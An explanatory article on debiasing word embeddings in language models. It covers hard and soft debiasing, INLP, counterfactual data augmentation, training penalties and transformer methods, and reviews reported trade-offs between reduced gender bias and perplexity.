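# Debiasing word embeddings and its cost to language-model quality

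## What does it mean to debias a word embedding?

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word in a computer model of language. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "nurse" is close to "doctor" and far from "gravel". Because the vectors are learned from human writing, they also reflect its stereotypes. In widely used embeddings, for example, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". Debiasing embeddings means changing the vectors directly to remove such social associations. The best-known method dates from 2016, and most experiments since have dealt with gender in English.

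Language models compute their predictions from vectors like these. An edit that takes out a stereotype can therefore also spoil the predictions.

### From words to predictions

Programs such as word2vec, which appeared in 2013, and GloVe build embeddings from large collections of text by tracking which words occur near which. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, worked with a typical product, a set of GloVe vectors from a crawl of the web: 840 billion running words, 2.2 million distinct ones, 300 numbers for each. The individual numbers have no ready interpretation. The useful information lies in the angles between vectors, which researchers measure by the cosine:

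$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen".

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, offer the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" or "clear" is likely and "refrigerator" is not. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, set out how a neural network gets from the words so far to such probabilities. The model holds a table $U$, the input embedding, with one row per word, and looks up the row for the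 current word. The layers above turn that row, together with what they have kept from earlier words, into a new vector $h$. A second table $V$, the output embedding, also has one row per word, and the product of row $k$ with $h$ is the score of word $k$. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(k \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(V_k \cdot h)}{\sum_x \exp(V_x \cdot h)}$$

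Debiasing can edit either the input embedding, which changes what the upper layers receive, or the output embedding, which changes the scores. Many models use the same table for both, an arrangement called weight tying. Press and Wolf found that tying cut one network from 66 million parameters to 51 million and improved its predictions.

Some transformers, the type of network behind current language models, tie their input and output embeddings, and others do not. According to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, GPT-2 and BERT tie them, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not, and the Qwen3 family ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) notes that tying remains standard in many small and medium models, including Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. The shared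 table is closer to an output embedding than to an input embedding. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B and, after aligning the tables linearly, found that the tied table had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied output embedding and 0.525 with the untied input embedding. Editing a tied table therefore changes both the input and output embeddings, but chiefly affects the output side, where the model makes its predictions.

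The origin of the vectors matters just as much. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) distinguish three arrangements. A model can use a ready-made embedding and keep it fixed, start from a ready-made embedding and keep adjusting it during training, or learn its vectors from scratch. The last two produce a co-trained embedding, which the model learns together with its other parts. If the vectors are ready-made and fixed, an engineer can edit them first and train the rest of the model on the result. Vectors learned from scratch can't be edited this way until training is over, and by then every other layer has adapted to the unedited vectors.

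### Perplexity

The usual measure of a language model's quality is perplexity, the exponential of its average negative log-probability per word on text it did not see in training:

$$\text{PP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. Lu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, the standard design before transformers, on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Before any debiasing, the model had a perplexity of 83.39. Its average loss was the natural logarithm of that number, about 4.42 nats per word (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). The model gave the correct next word a probability of about 1.2%, taking the geometric mean over the text. Lascarides explains in lecture slides for the University of Edinburgh that a perplexity of 64 is the uncertainty of a choice among 64 equally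 likely outcomes.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so equal increases in loss multiply perplexity by the same factor. An extra 0.1 nats per word would raise a perplexity of 83.39 to about 92, and an extra nat would raise it to about 227. Lascarides also warns that some text is easier to predict, so models can be meaningfully compared only on the same text. Measurements before and after an edit meet that condition, but perplexities from two different papers often don't.

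### Finding bias in the vectors

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) made the subject famous with an analogy found in a word2vec embedding of 3 million words and phrases from Google News. Subtracting "man" from the vector for "computer programmer" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "homemaker".

That result is weaker than it looks, because the standard code never returns one of the three input words, so "computer programmer" was not an available answer. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) lifted this restriction in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, the search returned "computer programmer", and for "man is to doctor as woman is to" it returned "doctor". The restriction does have a purpose. Without it, accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 0.74 to 0.21, largely because the search kept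 returning an input word ("man is to king as woman is to king"). Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings encode human biases but argue that analogies are a bad way to measure them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did not rest their case on one analogy. They had a program generate the 150 best pairs of words whose difference runs parallel to "she" minus "he", and asked ten US crowd workers about each pair. At least half the workers judged 29 of the pairs to be stereotypes, such as sewing and carpentry, and 72 to be appropriate, such as queen and king. (This method cannot pair a word with itself either.)

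They also measured bias without analogies. The gender direction, $g$, is the direction in the embedding space along which pairs such as "he" and "she" differ most. A word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", should have no component along it. Direct bias is the average size of that component over a set $N$ of neutral words:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

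The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. At $c = 0$, any overlap counts in full, and at $c = 1$, the measure is the average absolute cosine. For 327 occupations, with $c = 1$, it was 0.08. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of a little under 0.05, so the typical occupation leans only slightly towards one gender. These leanings are not random, however, since the occupations' positions between "she" and "he" correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is.

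Bias can also be indirect, appearing in the similarity between two words that don't refer to gender. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and by one calculation the gender direction accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Measuring each word's component along $g$ separately would not reveal this.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues introduced, compares whole groups of words. They adapted it from a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words at speed and quicker sorting indicates a closer association. The WEAT takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (say, male names and female names), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (say, career words and family words). Each target word gets a score for how much closer it lies to $A$ than to $B$:

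$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the gap between the two target sets, in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

The effect size has a maximum of 2. To get a p-value, the test reshuffles the target words into two new halves in every possible way and counts how often the gap exceeds the real one. On the GloVe vectors, flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50, and male names were closer than female names to career words, with an effect size of 1.81. The career effect size in human subjects was 0.72, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the WEAT's "subjects" are words, not people. With a related test, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues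 found that the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in those jobs in the United States, so the same vectors evidently encode both stereotypes and labour statistics.

All of these are intrinsic bias tests, which measure associations in the vectors. They do not measure what happens in a downstream task, where an application uses the model to do something such as sort job applications.

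### Hard debiasing, step by step

Hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, subtracts from each gender-neutral word its component along the gender direction. The procedure has three stages.

The method begins with ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as she and he, woman and man, daughter and son, and Mary and John. The differences between the paired vectors are not parallel, because some words have other meanings ("man the station") and each pair has its own associations. The method therefore centres each pair on its midpoint and runs a principal component analysis to find the direction that accounts for the most variation. In the Google News vectors, a single direction, $g$, accounted for most of the variation. If one direction is not enough, the method can keep several and work with a gender subspace.

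Next comes neutralising. Every neutral word $w$ loses its part along $g$, and the method stretches what is left back to length 1:

$$w \leftarrow \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w \cdot g)\,g\|}$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues defined neutral words by listing the exceptions. They used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries. They treated all other words as neutral, so the edit covers about 99.8% of the vocabulary and treats "gravel" the same way as "nurse".

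The last stage, equalising, deals with pairs that should differ in gender and in nothing else. "Babysit" lies much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", even after it has lost its own gender component, because the two grandparents differ in other respects too. For each such set, with mean $\mu$, let $\nu$ be the part of $\mu$ at right angles to the gender direction, and write a subscript $g$ for the part of a vector along it. Each member of the set becomes

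$$w \leftarrow \nu + \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{w_g - \mu_g}{\|w_g - \mu_g\|}$$

The two words now differ only in gender, where they sit at equal distances on either side of the centre. Any neutralised word is therefore equally close to both.

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding has the gender direction (1, 0), with "he" at (1, 0), "she" at (−1, 0) and "nurse" at (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between "nurse" and "she" is 0.6. Neutralising "nurse" removes its first coordinate, leaving (0, 0.8), which is then rescaled to (0, 1). Its cosine with both "she" and "he" is now 0, so the edit has removed all of the word's direct bias.

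Suppose a network was trained on the original vectors, and one unit in the layer after the embedding multiplies the two coordinates by −2 and 1 and adds the results. This unit gave 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 for the old "nurse" vector, but it gives 1 for the new one, (0, 1). Training adjusted every later layer to a value of 2 for "nurse". The later layers can adjust to the change if the model trains further, or trains from the start on the edited vectors. Otherwise, they apply their old weights to a vector that never represented "nurse" in training.

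Rescaling the edited vectors to length 1 can cause further unwanted changes. The Google News vectors already had length 1 when Bolukbasi and colleagues edited them, so restoring that length did no harm. But the vectors inside a language model vary in length. In OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that the length of a word's output vector rises with the word's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declines. A word's score is the product of its output vector with $h$, so setting all the lengths to 1 would change the scores of words that have nothing to do with gender.

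### Soft debiasing, INLP and the alternative

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a milder version. Soft debiasing looks for one linear transformation $T$ to apply to the whole embedding, and chooses it to balance two aims:

$$\min_T \;\|(TW)^\top(TW) - W^\top W\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\|(TN)^\top(TB)\|_F^2$$

Here $W$ holds all the word vectors, $N$ the neutral ones and $B$ the gender subspace. The first term penalises any change in the similarities between words, and the second penalises any gender component that remains in the neutral words. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A very large value reproduces the neutralising step of hard debiasing; the authors used 0.2. In their tests, soft debiasing removed less of the stereotyping than hard debiasing did.

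Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is based on the view that removing one direction, or even ten, is not enough. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict from a word's vector whether the word leans male or female. They then project the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, deleting the components it uses, and train a new classifier on what remains. They repeat this until no linear classifier does better than chance. After ten rounds, a linear classifier had 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after deleting ten hand-picked directions. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, linear accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Each round also removes at least one dimension from the space. This did no visible harm to word similarity, as agreement with human ratings on the SimLex-999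 benchmark rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Still, so many rounds may be unnecessary. A follow-up, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), reached comparable protection against linear classifiers with a single well-chosen projection. This disturbed the neighbours of random words less, although INLP did better on the WEAT.

The main alternative to editing vectors is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). It copies sentences from the training text, swaps the gendered words in each copy, and adds the copies to the text, so that "he is a doctor" also appears as "she is a doctor".

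### The evidence that usefulness survived

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that hard debiasing cut the share of stereotyped analogies among the top 150 from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate ones stayed about the same. Before debiasing, the embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and afterward with "physician". To check that the embedding was still useful, they ran three standard benchmarks. Two, RG and WS, compare the similarity of word vectors with human ratings of how related the words are. The third is a set of analogy puzzles with known answers.

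| Benchmark (higher is better) | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (RG) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Word similarity (WS) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

On this basis, Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that the new embeddings "can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias".

The scores are real, but it is hard to see how they could have come out much differently, because neutralising removes only one dimension of 300. If two words each have a component of 0.08 along the gender direction, the average for occupations, the edit reduces their dot product by only 0.0064. More importantly, word-similarity benchmarks compare edited vectors only with each other, so they don't test what happens when a trained language model multiplies those vectors by unedited weights.

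The authors did not test a language model, but they foresaw one way that debiasing could make one less accurate. "Grandfather" is also a verb, so a language model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation". Equalising the two words removes this distinction. The authors proposed soft debiasing for such cases but did not measure the loss.

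## How much did early language models lose when their embeddings were edited?

Two years after hard debiasing appeared, Lu and colleagues applied it to the embedding of a trained language model, and the model's perplexity rose from 83 to 1,128. No later experiment on a similar model reported a comparable increase. A penalty applied during training raised perplexity by less than 3%, and in 2022 another group removed three gender directions from a trained model with little effect.

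All of these models were recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced, so the figures are out of date. They are still worth studying because the researchers edited the embeddings at different times and in different ways, which helps show what makes an edit harm a language model's quality.

### Editing a finished model

Lu and colleagues used a language model with two layers and 1,500 LSTM cells. (LSTM, or long short-term memory, is a kind of recurrent network built to carry information over many words.) The model learned its embedding from scratch on Wikitext-2, a text of 36,718 sentences, of which about 7,579 contained a gendered word. Because the embedding was trained together with the model, hard debiasing could only be applied after training. Lu and colleagues compared hard debiasing with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which meant training the model on the enlarged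 text instead.

To measure bias, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "He is a", and recorded the probability of an occupation as the next word. They then swapped the gendered word and repeated the test. For an occupation $o$ and a set of sentence openings $t$, the bias is

$$B(o) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\left[\ln p(o \mid t_{\text{he}}) - \ln p(o \mid t_{\text{she}})\right]$$

and the overall score is the average of $|B(o)|$ over all occupations. In one example from the paper, "doctor" had a log-probability of −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a", which makes it about 5% likelier for a man.

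| Treatment | Perplexity | Occupation bias | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.39 | 0.054 | |
| Hard debiasing after training | 1128.15 | 0.015 | −72% |
| CDA, grammatical swap | 84.03 | 0.029 | −46% |
| CDA, naive swap | 83.63 | 0.008 | −85% |

The naive swap replaces every gendered word with its opposite-gender counterpart. The grammatical swap is meant to skip words that refer to a named person, as in "Queen Elizabeth", and it uses part-of-speech tags to determine whether "her" becomes "him" or "his".

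Hard debiasing added 2.6 nats per word to the model's loss, which lowered the typical probability of the correct next word from about 1.2% to less than 0.1%. The grammatical version of CDA added less than 0.01 nats, so hard debiasing increased the loss more than 300 times as much. Its benefit was also rather small. A bias of 0.054 means that the probability of a typical occupation differed by about 5.5% between "he" and "she", and hard debiasing reduced this difference to about 1.5%.

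Lu and colleagues say the damage occurred because the layers above the embedding were "too well-fitted" to its final form. This is plausible given how an LSTM works. At each word, the network computes weighted sums of the word's vector and its own previous state. Some of these sums control gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. If the vectors change and the weights don't, the sums shift, making the gate values too high or too low. The faulty state then carries over to the next word, where another edited vector distorts it further. Since hard debiasing treats nearly the whole vocabulary as neutral, almost every word in a sentence adds to the error.

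### Was the comparison fair?

The comparison favours CDA because the model trained with it had its whole training run to adjust to the new text, whereas the edited model had no further training. Lu and colleagues did not try the obvious remedy, which is to freeze the edited vectors and train the other layers longer. The figure of 1,128 therefore shows the effect of an edit without further training. Anyone who planned to use the model would surely have tried to repair it, and how much of the loss that would have recovered is unknown.

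The bias test also favours CDA, especially the naive version, because it swaps gendered words exactly as naive CDA does when it adds a swapped copy of every sentence to the training data. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that naive CDA would be expected to remove the measured bias completely. Its 85% reduction is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a different test. The grammatical version, whose swaps differ slightly from the test's, reduced measured bias by only 46%. The naive version's slightly better perplexity (83.63 against 84.03 for the grammatical version) is probably due to chance, as Lu and colleagues suggest.

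The 72% credited to hard debiasing may also overstate how much stereotyping it removed. In this test, the model reads "he is a" and has to predict the occupation. Lu and colleagues describe editing the network's input embeddings. If they changed only those, the vector for "doctor" played no part in the test, and removing its gender component can't have lowered the score. The fall must then have come from changes to the vectors of the other words, or from the general damage to the model. A network that has become much worse at using context will probably also respond less to the difference between "he" and "she". The experiment does not separate these explanations.

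Even with generous allowances, a model that has lost 2.6 nats per word is useless, so the edit is still impractical. But the experiment is much better evidence about unrepaired edits than about embedding debiasing in general.

### Before or after training: two coreference models

The same paper contains a better test of timing. Besides the language model, Lu and colleagues debiased two systems for coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Given "The doctor ran because he is late", such a system should link "he" to "the doctor". Both systems learned from a standard collection of 2,408 documents and 1.3 million words. They measured bias as the difference between the scores for linking an occupation to "he" and to "she", and accuracy as F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

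Lee and colleagues' system used ready-made vectors and kept them fixed, so they could be edited only before training. Clark and Manning's system started from word2vec vectors and adjusted them during training, so they could be edited before training, after it, or both.

| Treatment | Fixed vectors: F1 | Fixed vectors: bias | Adjusted vectors: F1 | Adjusted vectors: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.20 | 3.00 | 69.10 | 2.95 |
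| Edit before training | 67.10 | 2.03 | 68.82 | 2.50 |
| Edit after training | | | 66.04 | 0.90 |
| Edit before and after | | | 66.54 | 1.38 |
| CDA | 67.40 | 1.03 | 69.02 | 0.93 |
| CDA and edit before | 67.10 | 0.51 | 68.50 | 0.72 |
| CDA and edit after | | | 66.12 | 2.03 |
| CDA and both edits | | | 65.88 | 2.89 |

Editing the embeddings before training barely lowered F1, by 0.10 points in one system and 0.28 in the other. This is expected if the damage comes from a mismatch between new vectors and old weights, because the upper layers here were trained only on the edited vectors. Editing after training lowered F1 by 3.06 points, a real loss but far less severe than the collapse of the language model.

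The edits that did less harm to model quality also removed less bias. Editing before training cut bias by 32% when the vectors were fixed, but by only 15% when they kept changing during training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the system relearned much of what the edit had removed, because a further edit after training lowered the bias again, from 2.50 to 1.38, which it could not have done if the vectors had stayed neutral. The later edit also disturbs the network in other ways, so this evidence is not conclusive, but measurements taken during training support the same conclusion. In both the language model and the coreference system with fixed vectors, bias grew as the loss fell, which suggests that the stereotypes in the text help a model to predict it. CDA limited this growth.

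CDA again worked well, cutting bias by about two-thirds in both systems while changing F1 by no more than 0.2 points. Combining it with an edit to the embeddings before training removed still more bias, but combining it with an edit after training overcorrected, leaving a bias in favour of women. The average bias was the same size whether or not each occupation's score kept its plus or minus sign, which can only happen if practically every occupation had moved to the female side.

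### A penalty during training

If the trouble with a late edit is that the other layers can't respond to it, one solution is to remove the gender component gradually, while the whole network is still learning. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, did this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\|NB\|_F^2$$

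The rows of $N$ are the vectors of the neutral words, and the columns of $B$ span the gender subspace, so the penalty is the sum of the squared gender components of all the neutral words. To find the subspace, the method took half the difference between the vectors in each gendered pair and kept enough principal directions to cover 50% of the variation. It recalculated both matrices at every step because the vectors kept changing. The penalty comes from the soft debiasing of Bolukbasi and colleagues, but their term for preserving the similarities between words is replaced here by the prediction loss, which penalizes changes that worsen the predictions.

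The authors trained a three-layer LSTM on each of three text collections: Penn Treebank (mostly news), Wikitext-2, and a sample of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They had each model write a million words, then counted how often each word appeared near male and female words. A word's bias score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency near female words to its frequency near male words, so 0 is neutral. The table gives the average absolute value of this score, where "near" means within ten words on either side.

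| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Penn Treebank: perplexity | Penn Treebank: bias | Wikitext-2: perplexity | Wikitext-2: bias | CNN/Daily Mail: perplexity | CNN/Daily Mail: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.56 | 0.74 | 67.67 | 0.70 | 118.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 62.83 | 0.63 | 67.78 | 0.61 | not reported | not reported |
| 0.1 | 62.48 | 0.64 | 67.89 | 0.65 | 116.49 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 62.50 | 0.70 | 69.07 | 0.70 | 116.19 | 0.34 |
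| 0.8 | 63.36 | 0.76 | 69.36 | 0.65 | 121.00 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 62.63 | 0.84 | 69.56 | 0.74 | 120.55 | 0.62 |

The loss in model quality was small throughout. The largest increase in perplexity was 2.8%, or less than 0.03 nats per word, on Wikitext-2 at the heaviest penalty. Lu and colleagues' edit had produced an increase nearly a hundred times as large, measured in nats per word, on the same collection. On CNN/Daily Mail, a moderate penalty lowered both perplexity, from 118.01 to 116.19, and bias, from 0.51 to 0.34.

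Bordia and Bowman nevertheless describe a trade-off. They argue that perplexity must rise as bias falls, because an unbiased model would predict male and female words with equal probability, while real text does not use them equally. Fairness may well require some minimum loss of quality, but these results don't show what it is. A heavier penalty did not reliably reduce bias. On all three collections, text generated under the heaviest penalty had a higher average bias than text generated with no penalty. They attribute such reversals to instability in the model.

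Bordia and Bowman also fitted a line relating each word's bias in the generated text to its bias in the training text, where a lower slope means less bias. At the heaviest penalty, the slope fell only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38 on Penn Treebank, from 0.29 to 0.27 on Wikitext-2 and from 0.22 to 0.21 on CNN/Daily Mail.

Scores for single words were also erratic. In text from the CNN/Daily Mail model, "makeup" scored 1.63 towards women with no penalty, 0.07 at a penalty weight of 0.1, and 1.09 at a weight of 0.8.

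The good result on CNN/Daily Mail also depends on how bias is measured. Bordia and Bowman calculated a second version of the average, using a window with no limit and giving less weight to more distant words. By that version, bias on CNN/Daily Mail rose from 0.43 to 0.79 at the same moderate weight, while on Wikitext-2 it fell from 3.48 to 2.25. They describe the two versions as following the same pattern, but on CNN/Daily Mail the versions moved in opposite directions. The word lists in the paper's appendix raise another doubt because they put "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones. This error doesn't affect the gender subspace, which doesn't depend on the order of words in a pair, but it would distort the bias scores if Bordia and Bowman used the same lists for counting.

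Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, tested the penalty separately on a larger sample of *Daily Mail* articles. Perplexity fell again, from 117.8 to 114.4. They attribute this to a slight regularising effect, in which the penalty kept the network from fitting its training text too closely. The gender bias of the vectors fell by 29%. But the link between occupations and gender in the model's predictions grew stronger, by 11% when the model predicted an occupation from a gendered word and by 29% when it predicted a gendered word from an occupation. In the same experiment, CDA lowered all three measures of bias and left perplexity almost unchanged. The evidence that the penalty does little harm to language-model quality therefore seems solid, but its benefit is much less certain.

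All the figures from Bordia and Bowman are for penalties on the input embedding alone. They also tried penalising the input and output embeddings together, and report that perplexity rose by far more than when they penalised either one separately, but they give no numbers. A large rise would make sense, because the output embedding turns the network's state directly into scores for the next word. When only the input embedding is penalised, the output embedding and the layers between can still compensate, but Bordia and Bowman point out that they can also learn the stereotype by another route.

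### Removing one direction at a time

Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, returned to editing a model without retraining it, but used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) instead of hard debiasing. They trained an LSTM three times, from different random starting points, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. Each run made 40 passes through the text, and they saved copies of the model along the way to track how gender developed in the vectors.

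Early in training, information about gender was spread over many of the numbers in each vector. It then became concentrated in one of them, called the "gender unit". After about four passes through the training data, a linear classifier given only this unit could tell male words from female ones with around 90% accuracy, compared with about 93% when given the entire vector. The unit mainly separated female words from all others, while information about male words stayed more widely spread.

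The authors then applied up to ten rounds of INLP, once to the model as it stood after the first pass and once to the finished model. In each round they found the direction that best separated 18 gendered words and deleted it from every vector in the vocabulary. For bias, they compared sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with versions about a man and a woman, and measured which of the two the network's internal state was closer to. (They call this a downstream measure, but it compares internal vectors, so it is really an intrinsic bias test.)

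Perplexity changed very little through the first three rounds, began to worsen at the fourth, and worsened further from the fifth. The paper shows this only in a graph, relative to the unedited model, so there is no exact figure to compare with those of Lu and colleagues. Three rounds also reduced bias strongly, and the authors call this number the "sweet spot" for their model. After more than six rounds, the bias in the vectors rose slightly, probably because no real gender direction remained and the classifier was fitting noise.

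The edit worked much better on the finished model than on the early one. The finished model started out more biased but ended up less biased, with an average score just above 0.01. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that once training has concentrated most of the information about gender in the gender unit, an edit can remove it without disturbing much else. They caution that rarer stereotypes may never become so concentrated, even in a large model, and could be harder to remove cleanly.

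The edit affected female and male bias differently. A single round sharply reduced the female bias of words such as "nurse" in the embedding, but it increased the average male bias of words such as "engineer". In the network's internal states, the first round reduced male bias more than female bias, and the authors have no satisfying explanation for the difference. Someone who looked only at the overall average after one round could miss both effects. Van der Wal's doctoral thesis, *Taking a Step Back* (2026), later extended the study to transformers.

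### Why the losses differed so much

Timing is the most obvious explanation, and an experiment by Basta and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Impact of Gender Debiased Word Embeddings in Language Modeling*, supports it. They trained word2vec vectors on Wikitext-103 (103 million words) and edited them with Bolukbasi and colleagues' published code before training an LSTM on them. On a text with equal numbers of men and women, perplexity was 1343.7 with the original vectors and 1343.6 with the edited ones. On short test sentences such as "he is a surgeon", the edited vectors gave perplexities 4% to 7% lower. So hard debiasing did no measurable harm to a model trained with the edited vectors from the start.

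This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. The same network had a perplexity of 340.5 on the balanced text when it learned its own vectors, so both of the models being compared were poor, and editing the vectors may not make a poor model much worse. The edit also barely reduced bias. Perplexity was 52% higher for sentences like "she is a mother" than for sentences like "he is a father" with the original vectors, and 50% higher with the edited ones. The gap was only 17% for the network that learned its own vectors, without any debiasing.

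Timing can't be the full explanation, because van der Wal and colleagues also edited a finished model without retraining it. Their edit, three rounds of INLP, removed more gender information than hard debiasing does, since it took the gender directions out of "he" and "she" as well as out of the neutral words. It also left new vectors mismatched with old weights, but the result was not disastrous.

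The difference probably arises because hard debiasing changes more than gender. INLP only deletes directions, whereas hard debiasing also equalises gendered pairs and rescales the edited vectors to length 1. If a vector has a length of 3 and a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction (the average for occupations in the Google News embedding), deleting its gender component moves it by 0.24. Shrinking it to length 1 then moves it by nearly 2, about eight times as far, and this change is unrelated to gender. Lu and colleagues don't report how long the vectors were or whether they restored the original lengths, so this explanation is a guess. Repeating their experiment without the rescaling would be an easy way to test it. The two models also differed in other ways. For example, van der Wal and colleagues used far more training text.

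Even an edit that only deletes information harms the language model if it is repeated enough times, as the decline from the fourth round of INLP shows. The directions removed in later rounds carry less information about gender and more about other things that the network uses.

The remaining factor is whether the model can adapt to the edit. In Bordia and Bowman's experiment, every weight in the network could adjust as the penalty took effect, and the loss in quality stayed below 3% even at penalty weights that made the bias scores unstable. But further training can also undo an edit. The coreference system that kept adjusting its vectors during training lost only 0.28 points of F1 when they were edited beforehand, and it kept 85% of its bias.

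## Do transformer language models lose as much?

Transformers have generally lost less quality than the recurrent network that Lu and colleagues edited, but some have still lost a good deal. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared five methods in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. The perplexity of GPT-2 rose from 30.2 to between 31.9 and 65.5, depending on the method. They also pointed out that the usual bias benchmarks give a perfect score to a model that answers at random, so a method can appear to reduce bias just by making the model worse.

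### Where to edit a transformer

A word2vec embedding has one vector for "nurse". A transformer also starts with one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word), but each layer then mixes in information from other tokens and produces a new vector, called a hidden state, for every position in the text. By the last layer, "nurse" has different vectors in "he trained as a nurse" and "she trained as a nurse". Removing gender from the embedding of "nurse" doesn't keep it out of these later vectors, because the layers can add it back from "he" or "she". Many debiasing methods for transformers therefore edit the hidden states.

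SentenceDebias, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2020, extends hard debiasing to hidden states. It begins with a list of gendered words, finds sentences that contain them, and makes a copy of each sentence with the gendered word swapped. The model turns every sentence into a vector, and a principal component analysis finds the directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ along which these vectors vary most. The method then subtracts those directions from any hidden state $h$:

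$$h \leftarrow h - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

In GPT-2, applying this to the last hidden state amounts to editing the output embedding. Word $k$ has the score $V_k \cdot h$, where $V_k$ is its output vector. If $P$ is the matrix that deletes the chosen directions, then

$$V_k \cdot (Ph) = (PV_k)\cdot h$$

because $P$ is symmetric. The scores are the same as if someone had deleted those directions from every row of the output embedding, including the rows for "he" and "she". Hard debiasing leaves such words their gender. SentenceDebias does not, so it takes away some of what the model needs to choose the right pronoun.

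### Five methods and three benchmarks

Meade and colleagues tested the small version of GPT-2, which predicts the next word, as well as BERT and its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

Two of the five methods give the model more training. CDA trains each model for 2,000 steps on a tenth of English Wikipedia with gendered words swapped. The dropout method uses the same amount of Wikipedia text without the swaps, but randomly switches off more of the network than usual during training. Its proponents think this keeps a model from learning unwanted associations.

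SentenceDebias and INLP remove directions from the last hidden state without changing the model's weights. INLP finds these directions by repeatedly training a classifier to predict whether a sentence contains a male word, a female word or neither. It ran for 80 rounds on BERT and related models but only 10 on GPT-2, because more rounds proved "unstable".

Self-Debias changes neither weights nor vectors. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, have the model read a text $x$ twice, once as it is and once after an introduction such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender". If a word becomes more probable after the introduction, the method treats it as suspect:

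$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{introduction}, x), \qquad \tilde p(w \mid x) \propto \alpha(\Delta(w))\; p(w \mid x)$$

The factor $\alpha$ is 1 when $\Delta$ is zero or positive and shrinks as $\Delta$ becomes more negative. Schick and colleagues chose not to set the probability of suspect words to exactly zero, partly because that would have made perplexity impossible to compute.

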